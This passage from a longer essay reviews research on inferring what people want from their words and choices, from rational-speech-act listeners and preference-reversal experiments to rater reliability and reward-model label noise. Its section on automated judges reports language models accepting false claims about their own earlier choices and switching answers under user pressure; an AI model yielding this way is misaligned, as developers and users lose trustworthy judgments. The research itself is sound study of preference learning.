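If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, hearing "do not go into the water" gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.58/(0.58 + 0.23), or about 0.72. The sentence has the same average reward under both hypotheses, so all of this evidence comes from what she did not say. Under hypothesis 2, "do nothing" would have been a much better option.

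The table also shows that the speaker's aim matters. Under hypothesis 1, this speaker says "do nothing" 21 per cent of the time, because the average result is no worse than if the speaker stays silent. A speaker who wanted to inform the robot that it should go round would never say it.

Changing one or two assumptions and keeping everything else the same gives different conclusions from the same sentence:

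| Assumption about the speaker | Probability of hypothesis 1 |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.72 |
| "Do nothing" never occurred to her | 0.56 |
| She chose her words at random (β = 0) | 0.50 |
| She could also have said "go round the water" | 0.52 |
| She could have said "go round the water", but "do nothing" never occurred to her | 0.34 |
| By "do not go into the water" she meant "go round" | 0.89 |

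The expected reward for going round is the probability of hypothesis 1, and the expected reward for staying still is the probability of hypothesis 2. The robot should therefore go round if the probability of hypothesis 1 is above 0.5 and stay still if it is below. In the fifth row it stays still, because an owner who wanted it to go round would probably have said so. The robot can't tell from the sentence which row is right. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2014) extend the rational speech acts model to listeners who are unsure what the words mean, which would let the robot average over the first and last rows. It would still need to know the prior probability of each meaning.

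### Literal and pragmatic listeners

A robot that interpreted language literally would avoid these complications. It would rule out going through the water and remain undecided between staying still and going round. This is often too cautious. Sumers and colleagues measured how much a listener can gain by reasoning about the speaker.

In one experiment, 99 people learned which kinds of mushroom were valuable in an online game and then advised tourists. Each adviser could give an instruction, which named a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gave the value of one feature, for example that blue mushrooms are worth −2. Advisers mostly gave instructions to tourists who were visiting only the patch in view, and descriptions to those who would go on to patches the adviser could not see.

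The researchers then gave the 2,772 pieces of advice to several simulated listeners. A listener that always picked the best mushroom would average 1.75 points on later patches. The literal listener averaged 0.79. Two pragmatic listeners that made a fixed assumption about how far ahead the adviser was thinking averaged 0.83 and 0.91, while one that inferred this averaged 0.94. That last listener did slightly better than one that knew the tourist's itinerary, because advisers did not plan exactly as the theory predicted.

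This is good evidence that pragmatic reasoning helps when its assumptions are roughly true, and the experiment made several of them true. Advisers chose from drop-down menus, so the listeners knew every alternative. The researchers had also told the advisers what each mushroom was worth, and so knew the right answer. The experiment did not test whether people know what they themselves want or are willing to say it.

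Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reach a more cautious conclusion using people's movements instead of their words. Suppose a robot sees someone walk along a pavement beside some grass and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the robot starts with even odds, and people who are allowed on the grass use it half the time, the odds are now 2 to 1 that it is forbidden. But if the person is trying to teach the robot, they would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so the robot should be certain that it is forbidden. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching will therefore be certain that the grass is forbidden even when it is allowed.

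Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly expecting a person to teach is at least as bad as wrongly expecting them not to. A person working with a plain robot, which doesn't expect teaching, does at least as well by teaching as by not teaching. The plain robot is also, by definition, the best partner for someone who isn't teaching. So a teacher with a plain robot always does at least as well as a non-teacher with a robot that expects teaching.

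They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the comparison, participants knew that another person would learn from their route. Even then, the plain robot was slightly better at inferring which colours were dangerous than the robot that expected teaching, although the difference was not significant. One reason may be that only 70 per cent of these participants fitted the teacher model better than the plain model. The robot with the water could also be wrong about its owner. If the owner just said the first true thing that came to mind, the robot's probability of 0.72 is too high.

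Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring wants, and the example works equally well for speech. Suppose three of a café's customers want coffee and six want tea. Of those who want coffee, two say "coffee" and one says "whatever's easiest". Of those who want tea, four say "tea" and two say "whatever's easiest". In Model A, everyone says "whatever's easiest" a third of the time, which matches the record exactly. Model B wrongly raises that rate to two-thirds for people who want tea, and so gives the nine remarks a quarter of the probability that Model A does. But if both models treat coffee and tea as equally likely beforehand, Model B is better for inferring what the three vague customers want. It gives tea a probability of two-thirds, which is the true share, while Model A gives it a half.

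Model B does better only because its mistake about speech offsets a mistake about how many customers want tea. With the right starting probabilities, Model A would also assign tea a probability of two-thirds. In practice nobody has a record of what the customers wanted, so a developer can check a model's predictions but not whether two of its mistakes are cancelling out.

### Radical interpretation and charity

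The robot already knows English, but Donald Davidson asked in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker whose language they did not know. Suppose someone says "Es regnet" while it is raining. The interpreter can conclude that the words mean "it is raining" only by assuming that the speaker believes it is raining. If the speaker thought it was snowing, the words might mean "it is snowing". The remark depends on both the speaker's beliefs and the meaning of the words, just as behaviour depends on both a reward function and a human model.

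Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, by the interpreter's own standards, and to work out what their sentences mean from there. He later added desires to the theory in *Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action* (1980). There he started from which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true and used decision theory to separate the speaker's beliefs from their desires.

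In a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis posed the problem in a form very close to Armstrong and Mindermann's. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked what Karl believes, wants and means. His several principles for answering this included that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis called charity, is that Karl should mostly believe and want what he ought to, with allowances for how his life may have misled him. A third is that Karl is normally truthful. Lewis held that a proof that the known principles allowed two perfect solutions would show only that philosophers had not yet found all the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not contradict him, because it concerns what follows from behaviour without such principles.

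The principle of charity is partly an assumption that speakers are rational, in that they are fairly consistent and act for reasons. This assumption doesn't rule out an account in which a speaker is fully rational and wants only to say what they say. Lewis's interpreter rejects that account by also making an assumption about what people want, which is that they do not normally want such things.

Critics have objected that charity makes people too sensible. Richard Grandy's *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) describes a guest who arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in plain view with a martini glass is drinking water and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden. If we interpreted the guest's remark as true, we would take it to be about the man in the garden, whom the guest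 has never seen. Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which we assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as ours are. We then attribute to the guest the mistake we would have made.

Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett objected on empirical grounds in *Rationality and Charity* (1983). Psychologists have found that people make systematic errors in reasoning, they argued, so an interpreter should be willing to find a speaker irrational when the evidence supports it. Davidson answered such objections by arguing that we can recognise an error only against a background of beliefs that make sense. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much error to allow, and a system that learns what people want needs a fairly detailed answer to that question.

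The principle of humanity handles mistakes better than the principle of charity does, and it is the better guide for interpreting ordinary people. But it is still a human model, and it can mislead interpreters about errors they share with the speaker, because they may not recognise these as errors.

### Language models as interpreters

If understanding people requires an interpreter that resembles them, a language model trained on human writing may be similar enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing known biases can make models of humans accurate, because the list may omit important ones. A language model doesn't need such a list because it has learned from a huge number of examples how people use sentences like "do not go into the water". It can tell a robot to go round the water without anyone specifying a choice set or a value for β.

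According to this reply, interpretation does require assumptions, but training has already supplied them. That is largely true for ordinary requests. For harder cases, it matters which habits of interpretation the models have learned.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared how people and language models available in spring 2024 infer preferences from choices. They used an earlier experiment in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87, and GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's than to that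 of any rational model the researchers tried.

So the model interpreted choices much as people do. But people's own rankings of the sweets correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes choosers are noisily rational, and real choosers are less rational than that. Liu, Geng and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with what people had done in 9,831 choices between gambles. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with a rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule, but only at 0.61 with people's actual choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had done. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were less rational but no more accurate.

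An interpreter like this would often agree with a person's friends about what the person wants, and would share the friends' mistakes. Suppose someone buys lottery tickets because they overestimate small chances. An interpreter who assumes they calculated correctly has to conclude that they enjoy gambling. A language model could also make the opposite mistake and learn from such purchases that the tickets are worth the money. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) considers misinterpreting people's preferences from their behaviour as one possible source of language models' biases.

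Later work has found similar problems in other settings. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), language models play a game in which everyone picks a number and the winner is closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick 50 on average, the best choice is about 33. If the others also reason this way and pick 33, the best choice is about 22, and so on towards zero. Most of the models picked lower numbers than people do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they overestimated how logical their opponents were, whether these were first-year students or experienced scientists.

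*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) examines how 12 language models themselves choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The researchers varied the situation, telling the models, for example, that the buyer had earned a treat or was making an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the better product more often in the indulgent situations, as people do. According to the theory the paper tests, such situations make people care less about price and more about quality. Among the models whose sensitivity the researchers could measure, both changes occurred in only 26 per cent of combinations of model and situation. The models can therefore make choices similar to people's without weighing price and quality in the same way. This doesn't show that they misinterpret people, because a system could understand how shoppers think without thinking that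 way itself.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, using nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. It measured how much probability models from three open families assigned to each person's actual response. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made the predictions worse. The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason, but it is growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the underlying text predictors kept improving. This may be because developers reward correct answers, which people often don't give.

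This does not seem to be an unavoidable result of further training. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on some of the same experiments, predicted people's responses better than the model it was built from, including in experiments it was not trained on. Predicting what people say still doesn't separate their wants from their mistakes, but it at least gives a more realistic picture of the speaker.

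Individual speakers are harder to predict. Binz and colleagues also gave the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details where available, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses. An interpreter that has learned how people generally use words may therefore do well on average but still misunderstand someone who uses them differently.

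## Experiments in psychology and economics on how people state preferences

Most of the human models described so far treat people's errors differently but assume that each person has one reward function and that every question measures it. If so, two logically equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking of the options, apart from random errors. Economists and psychologists call this procedure invariance, and since the late 1960s they have tested it by asking about the same options in different ways.

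### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. They asked 173 male students which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it than for the long shot.

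The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them, or 73 per cent, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83 per cent of students never showed it. Students rated their preferences about as strong when they later reversed them as when they did not, so they weren't close to indifferent between the bets.

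No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each student answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still reversed every time they chose a safe bet, and five sometimes did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. At those last prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safe bet, which he preferred, and then buy the safe bet from him for 400. The experimenter would then own both bets again, be 150 points richer, and could repeat the process.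 Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused to change either answer, insisting that both reflected how they felt.

Random slips in reporting a single preference cannot account for Lichtenstein and Slovic's data if the slip rates don't depend on which bet the student prefers. They tested a model in which a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, has the same preference in both tasks, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. To match the answers in the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

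So at least one of the two answers does not directly reflect a fixed preference, though the experiment does not establish which. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little, whereas a choice has no such starting point. Their remaining experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The size of the possible win affected only prices, while the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

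*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a later experiment in which Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman added a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.50, then takes $5 in cash over the long shot. She has overpriced the long shot relative to her own choices. Nearly two-thirds of reversals fitted this pattern, and only 10 per cent involved choices that contradicted one another. Slovic warns that "overpricing" here means only that the price is higher than choices imply, so calling the price wrong requires taking choices as the standard.

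In other cases the choice looks like the less considered answer. Slovic reports a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people chose between them, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in so that the two were equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic thinks choosing encourages people to go by the most important feature, because that is easy to justify. The percentages cannot show whether this is a sound principle or a shortcut, because that is a question about values.

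### Choices that go round in a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for contradictions within a single procedure. He designed five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before but won slightly more often, and the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Cards showed the odds as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart. Anyone following this rule would prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

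He tried this on 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern, and gave them each pair 20 times over five weeks. Judged by what they chose most often, six of the eight had circular preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student chose each gamble over the next on 75 to 85 per cent of trials but the first over the last on only 15 per cent, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. A second study used hypothetical college applicants, and 15 of the 36 students who tried it went on to the main test. None of them realised that their choices were circular, and a few denied it emphatically.

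Tversky selected people who were likely to be inconsistent, and he said he was asking whether such cycles can occur, not how common they are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later re-examined his data and more than 20 other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), and argued that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. According to Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, early replications of the gambling task supported Tversky, but more recent work has questioned how strong the evidence is.

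Much of the dispute is about noise. Suppose the student above had a consistent order in mind on every trial, but the order changed from one trial to the next. Majorities could then form a cycle, as they do for Condorcet's three raters, although the student never held a circular preference. But this explanation also limits how rarely the student should choose the first gamble over the fifth. The student chose the first over the third 70 per cent of the time, the third over the fourth 80 per cent, and the fourth over the fifth 85 per cent. At least one of these preferences was therefore absent on at most 30 + 20 + 15 = 65 per cent of occasions. On the other 35 per cent or more, the student should have chosen the first over the fifth. That would be at least seven trials out of 20, but the student did so on only three. This counts against the explanation, but with so few trials the difference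 could easily be chance.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe the general problem as deciding whether a pattern shows "true violations" or only random errors, and they use an explicit error model to do so. So even the finding that someone's preferences are inconsistent depends partly on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something at a price based on their answers. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 for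 those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

The researchers repeated this with something that has no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. After hearing a sample, 132 people said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents. Everyone wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds. In another version with 90 students and longer noises, social security numbers changed the price people demanded but not where they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus. This suggests that the number affected how people expressed their dislike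 in money but not the dislike itself.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the 10-cent and 50-cent experiment with 116 students in Bologna. They found a statistically insignificant difference of 29 per cent, about half the original. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the replication was too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizeable one. Nearly half of its participants' prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to lower them. The two experiments are hard to compare directly because the data from the original no longer exist.

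*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results, finds that anchors have a large effect on judgements in general, even after allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people are rewarded for accuracy. Both conditions held in the keyboard experiment, so anchors probably affect prices elsewhere too, but by less than the threefold difference found there. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, also describe earlier results on what people will pay as inconsistent.

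### A third option

Suppose a café sells a large coffee for $4 and a small for $2.50, then adds a medium for $4.20. Nobody should want the medium, because the large is bigger and cheaper. But the medium may make the large look like a bargain and draw customers away from the small. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect in 1982 in choices among products such as cars, restaurants and beers.

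The result conflicts with human models in which every option has a fixed reward and a random error that doesn't depend on the menu. In these models, adding an option can take customers from the others but cannot make any of them more popular. The formula of Jeon and colleagues has the same property, so it cannot reproduce the effect with fixed rewards and a fixed β. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) later found that the effect depends heavily on presentation. It appeared when numbers described the options, and mostly vanished when people saw pictures or could sample the products. When the effect occurs, it shows that the menu affected some people's choices, but not whether their choices from the menu with two coffees or the one with three reflect what they want.

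### Surveys that put a price on public goods

Governments sometimes need a value for things that nobody sells, such as clean air or a wetland. In one method, contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay in an imaginary market. Their answers may differ from what they would pay in a real one, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* gathered 115 estimates of this gap for consumer products from 77 studies. In an earlier review of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues (2005) found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, though the ratio was far higher in a few studies.

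A real payment is a reasonable measure of how much someone values a box of chocolates, but it is less reliable for public goods. Someone who wants a cleaner lake may pay nothing towards it in the hope that others will. Their real contribution then understates how much they value a cleaner lake, while their survey answer may overstate it.

The amount people say they would pay for a good can also barely change with how much of it is on offer. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Kahneman and Jack Knetsch in which people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The survey described even the largest number as only about 2 per cent of the bird population,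 so people may have thought they were pricing three similarly small problems.

People respond much more to quantity when they see more than one quantity. Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to price ordinary goods such as toilet paper and tuna. According to Ariely and colleagues, the price difference between a large and a small quantity was 2.5 times as big when the same person priced both as when different people priced each. The same answers could arise because comparing quantities helps people express how much they care about quantity, or because it makes them think quantity is supposed to matter and they answer accordingly.

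### Constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic concludes from such results that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of reporting one they already had. On this view, people think of different considerations when choosing than when pricing, and neither of the resulting rankings existed beforehand. He applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further and argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

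In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed an alternative, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people do have consistent preferences, but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect them. In his view, their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and reveal little about what they want.

Plott had himself tried to make preference reversals disappear. In 1979 he and David Grether ran experiments that they said were designed to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Slovic says they addressed 13 possible flaws, including that the original experimenters were psychologists and might have made participants behave oddly, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of participants, and still found many reversals. Two teams finally got rid of them in the 1990s,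 in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Plott's hypothesis predicts this, but we would also expect it if people who lose money by being inconsistent adopt a rule and stick to it. A better test is whether people with different starting points arrive at the same preference, since a preference that existed all along should not depend on how someone discovers it.

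In an experiment of this kind, Ariely and colleagues first asked 53 students about a payment of either 10 cents or a dollar, then had them bid in groups of six to eight for the chance to earn money by listening to the unpleasant noise. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not converge with each other. The average payment for a noise was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. Someone watching only one group would have seen the bids settle in an orderly way and could easily have taken them for discovered preferences.

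Nine rounds is not much practice, and few people have views about the price of a noise, so the evidence doesn't rule out that people discover stable preferences for things they buy every week. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, report that most researchers favour a middle position, that people construct their preferences when something is new to them. On either account, a first answer to an unfamiliar question is weak evidence of a lasting preference, and a developer who asks each rater about each pair of AI answers once will mostly collect first answers.

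### How economists decide which choices to count

Economists usually assess a policy by assuming that someone who chooses A over B is better off with A. When the same person also chooses B over A, economists face a practical form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to deal with it that doesn't require a theory of what people truly want. They describe each decision by its options and its frame, meaning features of the situation, such as the order of a menu, that may affect the choice but don't affect how good the options are. In the simplest version of their rule, A counts as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame.

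This rule never ranks options in a circle. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If we offer all three at once, they have to pick one. If it is A, they have chosen A when C was available, so C no longer counts as better than A. Picking B or C would rule out one of the other two rankings in the same way.

Because the rule is cautious, it may leave a lot undecided. Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a keyboard after thinking of a low number and up to $56 after thinking of a high one. Under the rule, she is better off buying it at $10 and better off not buying it at $60, but the rule doesn't determine which is better at $30.

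To narrow the range, Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard suspect choices if there is evidence beyond the choices themselves that the person misunderstood the options. One of their examples is an American in London who looks left, sees a clear road and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitor wanted to be hit, and facts about attention and habit explain the error. The keyboard case is harder because the student understood what the keyboard was under both numbers, so it isn't clear which answer is suspect.

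This method requires the analyst to decide first which features belong to the frame and which to the option, and then which choices reflect a misunderstanding. Both judgements come from outside the data. For example, a commenter on Armstrong's post raised the possibility that the student enjoys being swayed by her number, in which case the number would not belong to the frame.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2007 that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, as long as the analyst adds an assumption about what people care about. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads four times in a row. Someone is offered a choice between winning $11 if the next toss is heads and $10 if it is tails, and she chooses tails. If we assume she cares only about money, we can infer that she wrongly thinks tails is more likely, and that she would have chosen heads if she had known the odds.

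The inference depends on assuming that she cares about the money and not about the coin. If she likes backing the side that is "due", she made no mistake, just as in Armstrong and Mindermann's fully rational pair. The assumption is very plausible for a coin, and it makes a precise conclusion possible. But the method works best where an observer can check people's beliefs against the facts. Lichtenstein and Slovic told their students the exact odds of every bet, so there was no obvious false belief to correct, and an economist would still have to decide whether the students' choices or their prices showed what they preferred.

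## Evidence from people who rate AI outputs

People who rate chatbots' answers are in much the same position as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. They see two unfamiliar options, pick one, and usually never see the pair again. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether such raters would notice if someone replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected.

### Swapped choices

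Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. On four of the 20 trials, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Wu compares this with an earlier experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87 per cent of swaps. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer in its place, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

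This does not prove that the first choices were arbitrary. Someone can prefer an answer for good reasons and still not recognise its wording a moment later, especially when the other answer is no longer on the screen. They may also notice the swap and decide that it isn't worth mentioning. The explanations that participants wrote suggest that both happened:

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps |
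|---|---|
| Matched the answer they had originally chosen | 69 |
| Matched the answer on the page | 42 |
| Too vague to match either | 71 |
| Objected to the swap | 18 |

In 69 cases, people defended the answer they had actually chosen while looking at the other one. Nine participants who never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire.

Wu argues that whether raters silently notice a swapped answer makes no difference to training, because a rating platform records only clicks. But nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work. The platform records the rater's first click, and the important question is whether the rater would make the same choice again, which Wu leaves for future work to test. In 42 cases, people found merits in an answer they had just rejected, but this is a better reason to distrust raters' explanations than their choices.

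Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This percentage alone does not show whether the participants had different tastes from the original raters, many of the pairs were close, or one group was careless.

### Automated judges

Developers often use language models as judges in place of human raters, so Wu ran a similar test on 15 models. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent.

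The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When Wu had them state their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting false statements rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Three other models also became significantly worse at detecting them, but six still caught nearly all of them.

In another version, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models that took this test in its intended form, the median model changed its choice 91.4 per cent of the time. Changing could be reasonable if the user's opinion is evidence of what the user wants. But a developer learns little from a judge that nearly always changes its choice, beyond what the user has already said. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, so current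 ones may behave differently.

### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

Wu also trained reward models, using two networks of different sizes, on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. Wu then measured their accuracy on separate comparisons with the original labels. The smaller network's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the training labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points at 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16 per cent of the labels were reversed for the smaller network and about 33 per cent for the larger one.

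Wu presents this as a warning that the usual accuracy test would miss a lot of corruption. It is also roughly what we should expect from random errors. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and then 30 per cent of the labels are reversed. A's share becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

A is still ahead, so a test that measures only which answer is better gives the same result. But the log-odds have fallen from 1.39 to 0.49, so the preference looks about a third as strong, which matters in RLHF even if the answers are ranked correctly.

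With limited data, random errors in the labels also damage the reward model's ranking of answers. Wu used reward models trained on partly reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the benefit shrank as more labels were reversed. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, although the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows how much of the raters' judgment survives, not whether that judgment was right.

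Errors that are not random can do more harm than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels on which the two answers' scores were closest, the signal almost disappeared. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps weakened it much less. Wu points out that close pairs are also where AI judges most readily accept a false account of their choice. But reversing every close label is harsher than real confusion, because a confused rater would still get about half of the close pairs right.

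### Reward collected or regret

When people train a robot or a game-playing system, they often compare short clips of its behaviour. Developers usually assume that people prefer the clip in which the system collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption, called the partial-return model, against one based on regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

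Let S(A) be the total reward collected in clip A. Under the partial-return model,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

For regret, let V be the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position. If actions have predictable results, then

regret(A) = V(start of A) − (S(A) + V(end of A))

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal and loses a point with every step. It takes two steps towards the goal in clip A and two steps away in clip B. It collects −2 in both, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. In clip A, V goes from −10 to −8, so regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In clip B, V goes from −10 to −12, so regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose A 98 per cent of the time, which seems much more realistic.

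When luck affects the results, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of each decision rather than its outcome. If someone should not have bought a lottery ticket, a clip of them winning has as much regret as a clip of them losing. The model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is a strong assumption in a difficult task.

To compare the models, the researchers taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. The workers then compared pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

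They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person chose. Guessing scores 0.69, the partial-return model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual choices well. A more direct result contradicts the partial-return model. When the difference in collected reward was held constant, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. Other models that take the van's final position into account might fit as well as the regret model does.

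The researchers could make this comparison because they had set the rewards themselves, which let them calculate what each model predicted. Nobody has a similar list of rewards for what a chatbot's raters value.

The choice of model also affects what can be learned from comparisons. Suppose the robot gained a point for every step instead of losing one. The totals for two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount, so the partial-return model would predict the same preferences. But the best plan would now be to wander forever without reaching the goal. Under that model, comparisons of clips of equal length therefore cannot show whether the robot should reach the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the best behaviour. With the real workers' answers, both models led to near-perfect play when there was plenty of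 data, and the regret model did so more often when there was little data.

### Mistaking regret for reward

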